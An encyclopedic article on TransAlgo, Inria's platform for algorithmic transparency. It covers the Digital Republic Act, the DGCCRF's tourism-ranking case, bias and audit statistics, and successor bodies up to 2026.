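# TransAlgo, Inria's platform for algorithmic transparency and accountability

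## Why did the French government want a platform for testing algorithms?

TransAlgo was a French research project to gather and develop tools for testing how algorithms behave. Inria, France's national institute for digital science, proposed it after parliament passed the Digital Republic Act in October 2016. Nozha Boujemaa, a research director at Inria, led the project. The telecoms company Orange described TransAlgo as a science platform exploring whether algorithms could help oversee other algorithms.

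Algorithmic transparency means disclosing that an algorithm is in use, what data it uses and by what criteria it decides. Algorithmic accountability means holding the organisation that uses an algorithm answerable for its decisions. A bank that publishes its credit-scoring formula is transparent even if the formula is unfair, but it is accountable only if a customer, a court or a regulator can make it justify a refusal. Many writers use the words more loosely. Pégny and Ibnouhsein, in *Quelle transparence pour les algorithmes d'apprentissage machine ?*, found so many senses of "transparency" that they sorted them into a descriptive family, which covers whether people can understand and explain a program, and a prescriptive family, which covers the norms it should meet. French law and policy add *loyauté*, or fair dealing, which means that a service should do what it tells its users it does.

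### What the Digital Republic Act required

The Digital Republic Act (*LOI no 2016-1321 du 7 octobre 2016 pour une République numérique*) required public bodies to be transparent about their algorithms. Under article 4, an administration that uses an algorithm to make a decision about an individual must say so in the decision. If the person asks, it must also supply the algorithm's rules and the main features of how it applied them. Article 6 requires administrations to publish online the rules of the main algorithms behind their individual decisions, though it exempts bodies with few staff. They had until October 2018 at the latest to do so. Article 2 adds source code to the administrative documents that the public can request. The Act keeps exceptions for protected secrets, including the security of the state's information systems.

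These duties go back to a 2014 study by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. The study recommended that anyone who bases decisions on an algorithm should have to disclose the personal data it uses and its general reasoning. In October 2014, Philippe Le Ray, a member of parliament, asked the government what it planned to do about the proposal in *Question écrite n° 67501*. The government replied in December 2016 by citing articles 4 and 6, but only "for what concerns relations between the public and the administration".

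Most private algorithms therefore stayed outside these duties. Article 4 did not require an insurer that priced a policy by algorithm to tell the customer, and article 6 did not require an online shop to publish its ranking rules. The bill dealt with online platforms separately. According to Frassa (2016), *Rapport sur le projet de loi pour une République numérique*, written for the Senate's law committee, article 22 defined platform operators and required *loyauté* in the information they give, and article 23 added further obligations. A duty of *loyauté* is harder to enforce than a duty to publish, because someone has to find out whether the information is true.

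Even the duty to publish proved hard to enforce. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes open government, reviewed France's commitments in *Transparency of Public Algorithms* and recorded that agencies were not yet compliant at the end of 2017. *Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics*, a June 2019 report by a group of students at ENA, the state's school for senior civil servants, similarly found that administrations had yet to absorb the new rules.

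The public was also uneasy about algorithms used outside the administration. The Act tasked CNIL, the French data protection authority, with leading a debate on the ethics of digital technology, and CNIL chose algorithms as the subject. According to CNIL's *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (2017), its president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, opened the debate on 23 January 2017 by observing that algorithms were present in every sector, from culture to finance, and that they frightened the French.

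### The 2016 report and the case against new regulation

The proposal for a testing platform predates the Act by five months. On 27 October 2015, the secretary of state for digital affairs asked the Conseil général de l'économie (CGE), the economy ministry's advisory body, how France should regulate "content-processing algorithms". The term covered web algorithms that filter content, order search results, make recommendations, calculate scores or predict events such as a loan default. Two state engineers, Ilarion Pavel and Jacques Serris, answered on 13 May 2016 in *Modalités de régulation des algorithmes de traitement des contenus*.

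Pavel and Serris rejected new rules for algorithms as a sector. They thought the main legal problem was applying existing law. Discrimination in hiring or lending was illegal whether or not a computer was involved, and consumer law already banned misleading claims. In 2014 the Conseil d'État had recommended three safeguards: real human involvement in decisions, procedural guarantees with transparency, and checks on algorithms' results. The people Pavel and Serris interviewed considered the checks on results the most important for business.

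French authorities rarely checked how algorithms worked, and the competition authority's decisions on Booking and Google did not depend on such checks. In the case of Booking, a hotel-booking site, the authority examined the contract terms that the site imposed on hotels. In September 2015, it criticised Google for suspending an advertiser's account, on the grounds that the published conditions were unclear.

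Machine learning made the work harder still. Pavel and Serris explained that in conventional credit scoring, the bank computes a number from salary, age, profession and length of employment and compares it with a threshold, so an employee can tell a rejected applicant roughly what went wrong. A learned model calculates the risk of default from the bank's past experience with borrowers, using many internal parameters spread across its whole structure, so reading it does not show why a particular applicant was refused. Terms of use were another obstacle, because they often forbid automated queries, which can in practice stop an outsider from testing a service at all. The two engineers suggested that regulators might ask for an exception.

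Some French authorities were better equipped than others. The financial markets authority had five people watching the market and four quantitative specialists for investigations, and CNIL and the online gambling regulator could also run technical tests. Elsewhere in the French government, the available methods were slow and took too many people. Other countries had the same problem. Julie Brill, a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in February 2015 that the agency had needed nearly four years to study credit scores in car insurance alone, and that no federal agency could examine every score in use. The next month the FTC created a technical research office, which had nine people when Pavel and Serris wrote. In Germany, a network of 16 consumer centres investigated websites by typing in queries by hand, and did not analyse the algorithms behind them.

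One weakness in Pavel and Serris's argument is that, as they acknowledged, investigators had identified few unlawful practices that stemmed directly from an algorithm. Inria had taken part in a three-week experiment on airline tickets that gave the airlines many chances to charge different customers different prices. The researchers found no systematic price discrimination, though prices moved so much that cause and effect were hard to separate. An American study of the same year reported mounting evidence that shopping sites did steer customers and vary prices. Because the tests were few and their results mixed, the report makes a stronger case for measuring the problem than for believing it was large.

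### The tourism ranking case

The report's most concrete evidence comes from the DGCCRF, the French consumer protection and anti-fraud authority. A company, which Pavel and Serris call only "X", ran a website that used a proprietary algorithm to rank tourist establishments based on users' contributions. People in the trade complained that the ranking was opaque and did not match what they knew of the establishments.

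The DGCCRF wanted to know whether the company ranked establishments the way it said it did. Its investigators took a sample of establishments and collected all the public data that went into the calculation. They applied the criteria announced on the company's website and compared the result with the ranking displayed there. Because some of the criteria were vague, they repeated the calculation with different definitions and weights. None of the resulting rankings matched the one on the site.

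The company barely answered the authority's questions during the investigation. Once the matter became a legal dispute, it challenged the method. It said that its algorithm took account of a new criterion, the age of the reviews, and calculated to 16 decimal places, so two establishments would almost never tie. With rounding to one decimal place, two hotels can tie at 4.3, and the order between them is then arbitrary.

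In this black-box audit, the investigators studied inputs and outputs without seeing the code. None of the weightings they tried for the published criteria produced the published ranking. This was a substantial finding about *loyauté*, since the company had told its users how it ranked. But the investigators could not tell whether the difference came from an undisclosed criterion, a manual adjustment, a finer calculation or a combination of weights they had not tried. Pavel and Serris therefore called the conclusion partial.

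The age of reviews could explain the mismatch only if it already counted when the DGCCRF ran its test, and in that case the description on the company's website was incomplete. To tell whether the company had added the criterion later, the authority would have needed to know which criteria the algorithm used on the day of the test, and it could not find that out from outside. It did pursue the company for misleading commercial practice, but it relied on all the evidence from its investigation, including the reconstruction. Pavel and Serris do not report how the case ended.

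They concluded that an improvised statistical method is not enough and is open to strong challenge, and that inspectors need to know an algorithm's criteria and their weights. Better software could have tried many more weightings and tested likely hidden criteria, which would have left the company less room for dispute, but it could not have made the company answer questions.

### Recommendation 1

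The first of the report's five recommendations was a "collaborative scientific platform" to develop software and methods for testing algorithms and to encourage their use. Pavel and Serris distinguished three kinds of check:

- identifying the data that an algorithm processes and exchanges, by watching what goes in and what comes out;
- testing the algorithm on a large enough scale to understand what it really does;
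- making explicit the quality of its results.

The DGCCRF had attempted the large-scale test with methods it developed itself. Ready-made tools existed in the United States, and Pavel and Serris described three that researchers had presented at an FTC conference in January 2016. AdFisher, from Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, tests how the information that online trackers collect relates to the advertisements a person sees. Sunlight, from Columbia University, tests which information in a Gmail user's mailbox advertisers are targeting. FairTest, also from Columbia, lets developers test their own software for unwanted associations in its results. The French platform was to serve both developers and people testing a service from outside, as AdFisher and Sunlight do, since the report also called for tools that would make data analysis "responsible by design".

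The plan was to start with a web portal that would bring together the French research community's testing tools. The portal might later become a software platform itself, with functions defined by a committee of experts and documented interfaces through which other programs could use them. The plan covered smartphone apps and software embedded in devices as well as websites.

Pavel and Serris proposed a steering committee of public authorities, academics, companies and citizens' associations. A committee of scientific experts would advise it, specify what the platform should do and evaluate projects. A centre of software engineers would maintain the tools and help outsiders use them. Research bodies and universities would do the research, and associations would contribute citizens' views to the design. Companies would contribute data and real cases, and could submit software components for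 testing. One or more academic institutions would run the project with public money, and companies could support it through an affiliation programme. Pavel and Serris did not specify an amount of funding or a date.

Parliament had been considering a different sort of platform. Article 23 of the Digital Republic bill provided for a citizens' exchange where users would give their opinions on whether online platforms met their obligations. The exchange would also develop tools for evaluating the platforms' practices, define indicators of compliance and regularly publish the results. The Senate removed this provision from its first-reading text, which the Sénat's *Projet de loi pour une République numérique* (2016) dates to 3 May 2016, ten days before the CGE report.

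Pavel and Serris proposed the scientific platform instead of the citizens' platform. Users' opinions can show that people distrust a ranking, as the complaints about company X did, but they cannot establish how the ranking works. Researchers with the right tools have a better chance of doing so. However, the scientific platform depended on companies volunteering, and it had neither the basis in statute nor the duty to publish findings about platform operators that the citizens' platform would have had.

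For enforcement, Recommendation 2 proposed a separate office of about six people inside the DGCCRF, most of them technical or scientific specialists. Any French regulator would be able to call on the office, which could in turn draw on academic laboratories. The state later created PEReN, a technical unit to serve its regulators. The research platform first needed an academic home, and Inria was an obvious candidate. Pavel and Serris had interviewed Boujemaa, then an adviser to Inria's chief executive, and Inria had told them of a bid to found I2-DRIVE, an interdisciplinary institute on data, values and ethics whose aims overlapped substantially with the platform's.

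## What was TransAlgo meant to do, and how was it organised?

### Launch and leadership

TransAlgo dates from February 2017 or earlier. Inria published a news item about it that month, under a title that translates as "TransAlgo: evaluating the accountability and transparency of algorithmic systems". The conference paper *Transalgo and DataIA* also dates from 2017. In December of that year, *Comment permettre à l’homme de garder la main ?* (Demiaux and Si Abdallah, 2017) described TransAlgo as a project that Inria was already leading. The report was written for CNIL to sum up the public debate on algorithms that CNIL had opened in January. Some accounts wrongly date TransAlgo to 2018 and link it to the report on artificial intelligence that a commission under Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, delivered in March of that year.

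*L'IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique ?*, written by three statisticians and a law professor (Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues, December 2018), still used the conditional nearly two years after Inria's news item, saying that the platform "would" archive automatic tools produced by five working groups. The paper may have repeated an older description, but its wording is no evidence that the archive was open by then.

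It is unclear whether a minister or Inria first announced the launch, which organisations joined as partners, or how much money the project had. It is also unclear whether Inria adopted any of the structure that Pavel and Serris had proposed.

The missing list of partners matters because a body that tests companies' algorithms may depend on those companies for money or data. Demiaux and Si Abdallah raised this concern about the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI. The Partnership on AI, an initiative of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others, was involved in the institute. Demiaux and Si Abdallah concluded that the composition of such bodies deserved particular attention.

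Boujemaa, who led TransAlgo, was also dean of DATAIA, a French research institute on data science, AI and society. The two also had a subject in common, and the 2017 conference paper presented them together. These links do not show that they shared staff or a budget, or that TransAlgo was formally part of the institute.

DATAIA may have grown out of the I2-DRIVE bid, as both were interdisciplinary institutes on data and society connected to Inria. These similarities do not establish that DATAIA was the same bid under a new name.

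### Algorithms that audit other algorithms

Boujemaa said in Orange's *Algorithms to keep other algorithms in line!* that the platform's ultimate objective was to develop algorithms that could audit the behaviour of other algorithms. Such a program sends a service many chosen inputs, records the outputs and compares them with a rule, such as the service's published criteria or a ban on discrimination. The German consumer centres did much the same by hand. Software can run thousands of queries in the time an inspector needs for a few dozen, and it can repeat the test when the service changes.

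Boujemaa also wanted to promote "accountable-by-design" algorithms, which would comply with legal and ethical rules from the design stage. A bank's lending system could, for example, store the data and model version behind every refusal, so that the bank could later justify the decision to a customer or a court. This approach needs the developer's cooperation, whereas an outsider can audit a service without it. To hold an organisation accountable under either approach, somebody still has to decide what counts as unfair treatment and require the organisation to respond.

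The third aim was to end what Boujemaa called the "information asymmetry" between the designer of an online service and its user, whether a private citizen or a professional. Boujemaa gave the example of a driver who cannot tell whether a satnav recommends a route because it is the fastest or because it passes places of commercial interest.

A tester could request routes from the satnav between several thousand pairs of addresses and use independent traffic data to estimate how long the alternatives would take. If the recommended route was often slower, and the slower routes passed more shops than the faster ones, the tester would have grounds for suspicion. But the pattern could have an innocent explanation, such as the satnav avoiding narrow streets that happen to have few shops, or having better traffic data than the tester. The DGCCRF had the same difficulty with the tourism site. Boujemaa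 therefore wanted services to be open about the data they used and their decision criteria, as well as how their algorithms behaved.

### The five working groups

Besse and colleagues list five working groups, whose names translate as follows:

- information-ranking engines and recommendation systems;
- machine learning: robustness to biases in data and algorithms, reproducibility, explanation and intelligibility;
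- data protection and control of data use;
- metrology (measurement) of communication networks;
- influence, disinformation, impersonation (photos, voice, conversational agents), nudging and fact-checking.

*Can Everyday AI be Ethical?*, the English version of the article by Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues, is looser. It calls the ranking group "Information filing engines and referral systems", which suggests document storage, and replaces robustness to bias with "cracking down" on it. Neither version names the groups' members or describes their tests. The measurements that follow are therefore examples of what a tool in each field could do, not a record of what the groups planned.

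For ranking, a tool could automate the comparison that the DGCCRF made in the tourism case. One simple measure of agreement is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in the displayed and reconstructed rankings. Five hotels form ten pairs, so if two are reversed, the agreement is 80%. For recommendations, a tool could measure how varied the suggested items are and whether they become less varied as the system learns about a user. Another French project, Algodiv, was already studying whether recommendation algorithms reduce the diversity of what people find online.

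A data protection tool could record what a phone app sends, to which companies and how often, and then compare the results with the app's privacy notice. It could repeat the test after the user withdrew consent. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, companies have to assess privacy risks themselves and be able to show an inspector that they control them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An inspector could compare the tool's independent measurements with the company's own assessment.

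Network metrology covers quantities such as speed, delay and the share of data packets lost. To check whether an operator slowed down a particular video service, a tester could send the same file twice over the same connection, once in a form that the network would recognise as that service's traffic and once in a neutral form. Ordinary congestion also slows downloads, so a single slow download would show very little, but a consistent gap over many trials at different hours would suggest that the operator treated the two forms differently.

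The group on influence and disinformation had the most varied subject, and no single measurement would cover it. To test nudging, researchers could show users two layouts of the same consent screen and count how many accept under each. To evaluate a detector of synthetic voices, they would need both the share of fakes it catches and the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Suppose 10 recordings in 1,000 are fake, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 10% of the 990 genuine ones. Of its 108 alarms, 99 would be false.

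Outside TransAlgo, the Institut des systèmes complexes de Paris Île-de-France had already built the Politoscope, a tool that lets the public see how political communities behave on social networks, especially Twitter. Demiaux and Si Abdallah thought it could help expose astroturfing, in which organised groups manipulate social networks to push their themes onto the political agenda.

The machine-learning group combined several properties that need separate tests. To test robustness, a tester changes the input slightly and checks whether the answer changes. Laurence Devillers, an AI professor at Paris-Sorbonne whom Orange also interviewed, gave the example of software that recognises an animal in a photo but may fail when the background changes or a few pixels are missing. To test reproducibility, a developer can train a credit model twice on the same data and count the applicants who receive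 a different decision. To test an explanation, a tester can change the factor it cites. If a bank attributes a refusal to low income but the model refuses the same applicant at any income, the explanation is wrong.

### Measuring bias: disparate impact

Besse and colleagues wrote their article partly to advance the machine-learning group's subject, and they based their measure of discrimination on disparate impact. American researchers have studied the concept since the 1970s. The usual formula is a ratio:

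disparate impact = share of group A that receives a favourable decision ÷ share of group B that receives one

Suppose a lender accepts 30 of 100 applicants from group A, the group that may be at a disadvantage, and 50 of 100 from group B. The disparate impact is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, where a ratio of 1 would mean equal acceptance rates. This is well below 0.8, a common threshold that comes from American employment guidelines.

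The calculation needs only decisions and group membership, so it suits a black-box audit. But a low ratio does not by itself prove discrimination. The lender might offer a large loan, accepting 20% of applicants from each group, and a small loan, accepting 60% from each. If 75 people in group A apply for the large loan and 25 for the small one, the lender accepts 15 + 15 = 30. If the numbers are reversed in group B, it accepts 5 + 45 = 50. The overall ratio is still 0.6, although the lender treats the two groups identically for each loan. An auditor would then have to ask why the groups apply for different loans, and whether the lender steers them.

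French law allows for such explanations. Besse and colleagues explain that an act of May 2008 defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral rule or practice that puts people at a particular disadvantage on a protected ground such as sex or origin. The rule or practice is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. In their English version, they write that French law addresses only discrimination against individuals. In the French version, they say more accurately that the law emphasises individual cases but also recognises discrimination against groups.

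A ratio of 0.8 or higher can also hide a problem. If a lender accepts 72% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio is 0.8, which meets the threshold, but the lender refuses group A at nearly three times the rate of group B (28% against 10%). The ratio also doesn't measure which applicants the lender accepts. A bank could choose the most reliable borrowers from one group and pick at random from the other, and the ratio would still be 1 if it accepted the same share of each.

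The certainty of the result also depends on sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, a standard 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 0.6 runs from about 0.42 to 0.86. The auditor could be fairly confident that the acceptance rates differ, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same acceptance rates, the interval narrows to between about 0.54 and 0.67. Tools that can run large tests are therefore useful even when the formula is this simple.

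Getting the data can be harder than calculating the ratio. An auditor who wants to compare ethnic groups has to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity, and European law strictly limits the collection of such information. Besse and colleagues point out that deleting ethnicity from the training data does not remove the bias, because shopping habits, opinions on social networks and location data can reveal it indirectly. A model can therefore discriminate by ethnicity even when its developer has no data on ethnicity and cannot compute the ratio.

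Some harms also develop over time, or appear in the quality of a prediction instead of the rate of acceptance. If a bank overestimates a borrower's risk, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher repayments make the borrower more likely to default, which seems to confirm the estimate. Besse and colleagues also describe genetic databases built mostly from people of European descent. Risk estimates based on them are likely to be much less precise for patients of African or Asian descent. An auditor would have to compare error rates between the groups to find this, since equal rates of positive diagnosis could hide it.

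### What CNIL and Villani's commission recommended

Two official reports discussed algorithm audits while TransAlgo was under way. The first was CNIL's, written by Demiaux and Si Abdallah after 60 partner organisations had held 45 events that drew about 3,000 people. The fourth of its six recommendations was to create a national platform for auditing algorithms.

They argued that the state already had some capacity but that demand was outgrowing it. The financial markets authority had relied on an analysis of an algorithm called "Soap" in a December 2015 decision concerning Euronext Paris and Virtu Financial Europe. Sector regulators without their own auditors were now turning to CNIL for help. The national platform would list the state's resources and needs and connect different authorities' people and equipment.

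Demiaux and Si Abdallah wanted the state to have access to the source code of conventional, deterministic algorithms, but they accepted that reading millions of lines was unrealistic for machine learning. Auditors could instead check the results afterwards or test the algorithm with fictitious user profiles. A public corps of experts could carry out the audits, or the state could approve private firms to do them against a common standard. They also hoped that companies and administrations would seek quality labels even where the law did not require an audit.

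TransAlgo appears under the fifth recommendation, on research, rather than under this fourth one. Demiaux and Si Abdallah said it aimed to stimulate work on these questions through a scientific platform. They called for significant investment in methods for testing whether an algorithm discriminates, correcting biased training data and generating explanations in ordinary language. CNIL thus treated TransAlgo as a source of methods and did not propose that Inria's researchers inspect companies. The national audit platform it wanted would have been a separate body or network.

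Villani's commission went further on enforcement three months later. It said France had almost no capacity to audit AI systems, even after the fact, and proposed a body of sworn experts who could examine algorithms and databases and test them by any means necessary. Courts, independent authorities and the Défenseur des droits, the public body that handles discrimination complaints, could call on these experts during investigations. The commission did not mention TransAlgo in its recommendations on audits.

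The commission described how such a test might work on a recruitment website. Auditors would submit large numbers of CVs from women and men with the same careers, chosen to represent the job seekers the site serves, and compare the interviews or average salaries offered to each group. The state could require the company to open a special interface for these artificial users. The commission recognised that a company might connect the interface to a fairer version of its software, much as carmakers had programmed vehicles to cheat in emissions tests.

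The commission also wanted people outside government to run audits. Associations and journalists would get help with obtaining data and reverse engineering, and citizens could donate their own data to researchers. Developers would carry out a discrimination impact assessment, modelled on the privacy assessments that the GDPR already required in some cases. The commission suggested free software to guide them, like CNIL's privacy tool. A platform such as TransAlgo could have supplied much of this software, including the tests for bias.

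The commission was more cautious than Boujemaa about the value of outside testing as evidence. It warned that observing an algorithm's behaviour or effects from outside would often not produce admissible evidence in a dispute, and that investigators might need to examine the system itself. Only the law could give Inria the right to do this, however good its auditing software was.

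## What did TransAlgo produce, and what became of it?

### Documented outputs

The known record of TransAlgo's work is very short:

- 2017: *Transalgo and DataIA*, a paper in conference proceedings. Its catalogue entry has no abstract, subject headings or author's name.
- 1 February 2018: a talk in Grenoble. Boujemaa (2018), in *Transparency and Accountability of Algorithmic Systems*, announced that it would cover the challenges of "accountable-by-design" data analysis and present the "TransAlgo initiative".
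- By late 2018: probably a web page, since Besse and colleagues made the project's name a link in their article.

There is no known software, dataset, workshop or audit report under TransAlgo's name, and no evidence that the tool archive ever opened. Besse and colleagues offered their own tools for detecting discrimination, but their introduction does not name any tools in the archive.

Inria's undated profile of Boujemaa also mentions no TransAlgo tool, although it introduces Boujemaa as the project's leader and lists earlier work in detail, including IKONA, an image search engine that won a benchmark competition. The profile dates from Boujemaa's time as director of DATAIA, so it covers at most TransAlgo's first two years. Members of the working groups may also have published tools under their own laboratories' names, in which case nothing would link those tools to TransAlgo.

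TransAlgo's last dated activity is the Grenoble talk, and the article by Besse and colleagues is the last dated mention of the project. There is no known notice of its closure.

### Boujemaa's move and the national AI strategy

In December 2018, the medical imaging company Median Technologies announced that Boujemaa would become its chief science and innovation officer the following month. The job covered its scientific vision and the development of iBiopsy, its platform for analysing medical images. Boujemaa was to run DATAIA until the end of 2018. The company did not mention TransAlgo, and no successor as project leader is known.

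It is unclear whether Boujemaa formally left Inria. A later profile by aivancity, a French school specialising in AI, lists Boujemaa as both chief science and innovation officer at Median and director of research at Inria. The Inria title may be out of date, or Boujemaa may have kept the rank while working elsewhere. According to the OECD's *Nozha Boujemaa*, Boujemaa later led digital ethics and responsible AI at IKEA's retail business, then became digital trust officer at the sports retailer Decathlon.

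No source says that TransAlgo ended because its leader left, although the timing might suggest it. The platform's last known activity came ten months before the announcement.

By September 2019, TransAlgo had no visible place in national policy. On 26 September, parliament's office for evaluating science and technology questioned Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's AI strategy. The transcript and slides in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019) do not mention TransAlgo.

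The omission is weak evidence that the project had closed, because the strategy had more than 60 tracked actions and Pailhès did not go through them all. But if TransAlgo was still running, it was not prominent enough to come up, even though Pailhès was personally responsible for subjects that belonged to no single ministry and gave ethics as the main example. When Cédric Villani, whose commission had inspired the strategy, asked about AI research at Saclay, south of Paris, Pailhès brought up DATAIA, Boujemaa's other project.

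Pailhès instead tied the control of algorithms to certification. In July 2018, the government had made the certification of AI systems one of the first two challenges in its *Grands défis* ("grand challenges") programme for innovation with a large social impact. In his slides, he proposed using this challenge as the basis for European and international work on controlling and certifying algorithms. He also listed the default publication of algorithms used by the state, which the Digital Republic Act already required in many cases.

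Certification and auditing overlap, but certification usually involves a company that has a reason to cooperate because it wants the certificate. The certifier can ask it for documents, data and access to the system. TransAlgo's auditing algorithms would also have been useful for examining the systems of a company that refused to help.

### REGALIA and black-box auditing

Inria later took up that harder case in a project called REGALIA. Benoît Rottembourg of Inria described the project in 2022 in *ERCIM News*, a magazine for European computer science research. He did not mention TransAlgo, and there is no known evidence that REGALIA inherited TransAlgo's staff, tools or money.

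In July 2022, the European Parliament approved the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two EU laws regulating large online platforms. Rottembourg expected platforms to have to audit their main recommendation, pricing and moderation algorithms systematically, much as banks had to adapt to new international rules after the 2008 financial crisis. He also expected them to give accredited experts and academics more access, which they could not refuse by citing their terms of use. In 2016, Pavel and Serris had suggested a similar exception to terms of use for regulators.

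Rottembourg thought it futile to hope for complete transparency from the most advanced companies. He put more faith in black-box tests, provided that experts ran them and the tests were sophisticated enough. He set four requirements:

- the queries must be statistically representative and reveal what the algorithm really does;
- the platform must not be able to recognise them easily as a test;
- they must cover enough of the possible behaviour to find any significant harm;
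- there must be few enough of them to avoid disrupting the platform or taking too long to compute.

The auditor also needs a standard to compare the results with. One of Rottembourg's examples was the complaint that Instagram removed pictures of "curvy" models in bikinis more often than equivalent pictures of other models. An auditor could compare Instagram's decisions with its own published rules on nudity, which is a test of *loyauté*, or with the law on discrimination. The first test requires pictures that the rules clearly allow, while the second requires pairs of pictures that differ only in the model's body.

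Suppose the auditor posts 200 such pairs, with the same pose, swimwear and background in each. Instagram treats both pictures alike in 170 pairs, removes only the curvier model's picture in 24, and removes only the other model's picture in 6. Only the last 30 pairs can show which body type is at a disadvantage, so the auditor looks at those. If body type made no difference, either picture in each of these pairs would be equally likely to be the one removed, and the chance of the curvier model's picture being removed in 24 or more would be about 7 in 10,000. The auditor could therefore be confident that Instagram treated these pictures differently.

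Whether the result holds for Instagram as a whole depends on the first requirement. If the auditor used only studio photographs posted from new accounts, the result might not hold for holiday snaps from accounts that are years old. Even a sample of 20,000 pictures does not solve this problem if it is unrepresentative.

#### Coverage and the number of queries

Showing that a bias is absent is harder than showing that it exists. If a platform treats 1% of queries unfairly and an auditor can recognise an unfair result on sight, the auditor needs 299 random queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995. An auditor who sends 299 queries and finds nothing unfair can therefore say only that the rate is probably below about 1%.

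That calculation is for one population of users, but an average can hide serious harm to a small group, so the auditor may want to check groups separately. With 2 sexes, 5 age bands, 20 countries, 4 types of account and 10 kinds of picture, there are 8,000 combinations. At 300 queries each, the audit would take 2.4 million queries. Sending one every ten seconds would take about nine months, and the platform could change the algorithm in that time.

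Rottembourg suggested the multi-armed bandit problem as one way to think about this trade-off. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown odds and must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to those that have paid well. For an auditor, each machine is a group of queries, and a "win" is a sign of unfair treatment. The auditor tries a few queries from each group, then concentrates on the groups that look suspicious. Rottembourg noted that advertising algorithms use the same mathematics.

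For example, an auditor with 2,000 queries and 20 groups could send 100 to each. If the true rate of unfair treatment in a group is 20%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Alternatively, the auditor could send 40 queries to each group, which uses 800, and divide the other 1,200 among the four groups with the worst results. Each of the four then gets 300 more, and the margin of error falls to about 4.5 points. (Proper bandit methods adjust after each query or small batch, but the principle is the same.)

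This saving has drawbacks. The auditor picked the four groups because their first results looked bad, and some of them will have looked bad by chance, so the final estimate should use only the 300 new queries. The auditor also cannot average all 2,000 results to get a rate for the whole platform, because the suspicious groups are now heavily overrepresented. Finally, the auditor may miss a problem in a group that happened to look fair in its first 40 queries.

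#### Platforms that behave differently under audit

A platform that recognises test queries can answer them more fairly than it answers its users' queries. Villani's commission had warned of the same danger, comparing it to carmakers cheating on emissions tests. The 200 pairs of pictures would be easy to spot if they all came from new accounts within an hour, with nearly identical pictures sent seconds apart. The auditor could spread them over many accounts and several weeks, but the audit would be slower and more expensive, and it might break the platform's rules on fake accounts.

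One check is to collect results from real users who agree to share them. If the platform removes 5% of the auditor's pictures but 15% of similar pictures from volunteers, it may have recognised the test. The gap could also arise because people who have had pictures removed are more likely to volunteer. To avoid this, the auditor would need to recruit volunteers before they knew how the platform would treat their pictures.

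Official access lets an accredited auditor send many more queries, but if they go through a special interface, the platform can identify every one and could treat them differently. The safest design would probably combine a large test through the official interface with a smaller, disguised test to check that the public version behaves the same way.

Even a well-designed audit may leave the cause uncertain, as in the DGCCRF's tourism case. For the Instagram complaint, the auditor could not tell whether the bias came from the training data, from users who reported some pictures more often, or from human moderators. A regulator might not need to know the cause to order a company to stop, but the company would need it to fix the problem.

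Two years later, researchers had still not settled on a standard method. In teaching slides that cite REGALIA, Le Merrer (2024), a researcher at Inria, wrote that it was "quite unclear yet" how to audit AI systems under the new European laws, including which algorithm to use and what guarantees it could offer. REGALIA was working on this open problem, and the tools that Pavel and Serris had hoped to gather in a web portal would have covered only part of it.

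### State bodies that test algorithms

The French government created PEReN in 2020 to give regulators technical help with digital platforms. PEReN's data scientists can write software and analyse data for an authority. The authority decides whether a company has broken the law. Pavel and Serris had wanted to put a similar office inside the DGCCRF, but PEReN is a separate service that works for several authorities.

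In January 2025, the government set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating the safety and security of AI. It brought together Inria, PEReN, the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the national testing laboratory LNE. Inria contributes research, and PEReN contributes its experience of working for regulators. Unlike TransAlgo, INESIA is limited to AI, a term that in its usual sense excludes many of the algorithms that worried French officials in 2016, such as a hotel ranking with fixed weights. INESIA also covers security risks, which were not among the subjects of TransAlgo's five working groups.

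CNIL also does more technical work on AI than it did when it recommended a national audit platform in 2017. CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) lists a partnership called PANAME for auditing the confidentiality of AI models, and a tool for tracing open-source models.

In a confidentiality audit, unlike a test for bias, the auditor checks whether people who query an AI model may be able to learn about the individuals in its training data, parts of which the model can memorise. In a common test, the auditor takes equal numbers of records that the developer used in training and similar ones that it did not, and tries to tell them apart from the model's responses alone. Random guessing would sort 50% correctly. If the auditor can sort 70% correctly, the model is leaking information about who was in the training data. For a model trained on hospital records, that could reveal that a particular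 person had been a patient.

The auditor has to know which records the developer used, so this test normally needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand the data.

### Public algorithms in 2026

These bodies mostly deal with companies and AI models. The Observatoire des algorithmes publics, which Soizic Pénicaud co-founded, focuses instead on public administrations, which have a duty to disclose their own algorithms. It gathers and produces information on the algorithms that French administrations use in order to make them more transparent. Members of parliament questioned Pénicaud about this work on 17 March 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Soizic Pénicaud*, 2026).

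If all administrations had met the Digital Republic Act's 2018 deadline and published the information in a form that was easy to find, an outside group would have much less need to compile it more than seven years later. The observatory therefore points to a more basic obstacle than the ones REGALIA studies, since nobody can audit an algorithm without first knowing that an administration uses it. Its existence does not show how many algorithms remain undisclosed, and some of those may fall under the Act's exceptions.
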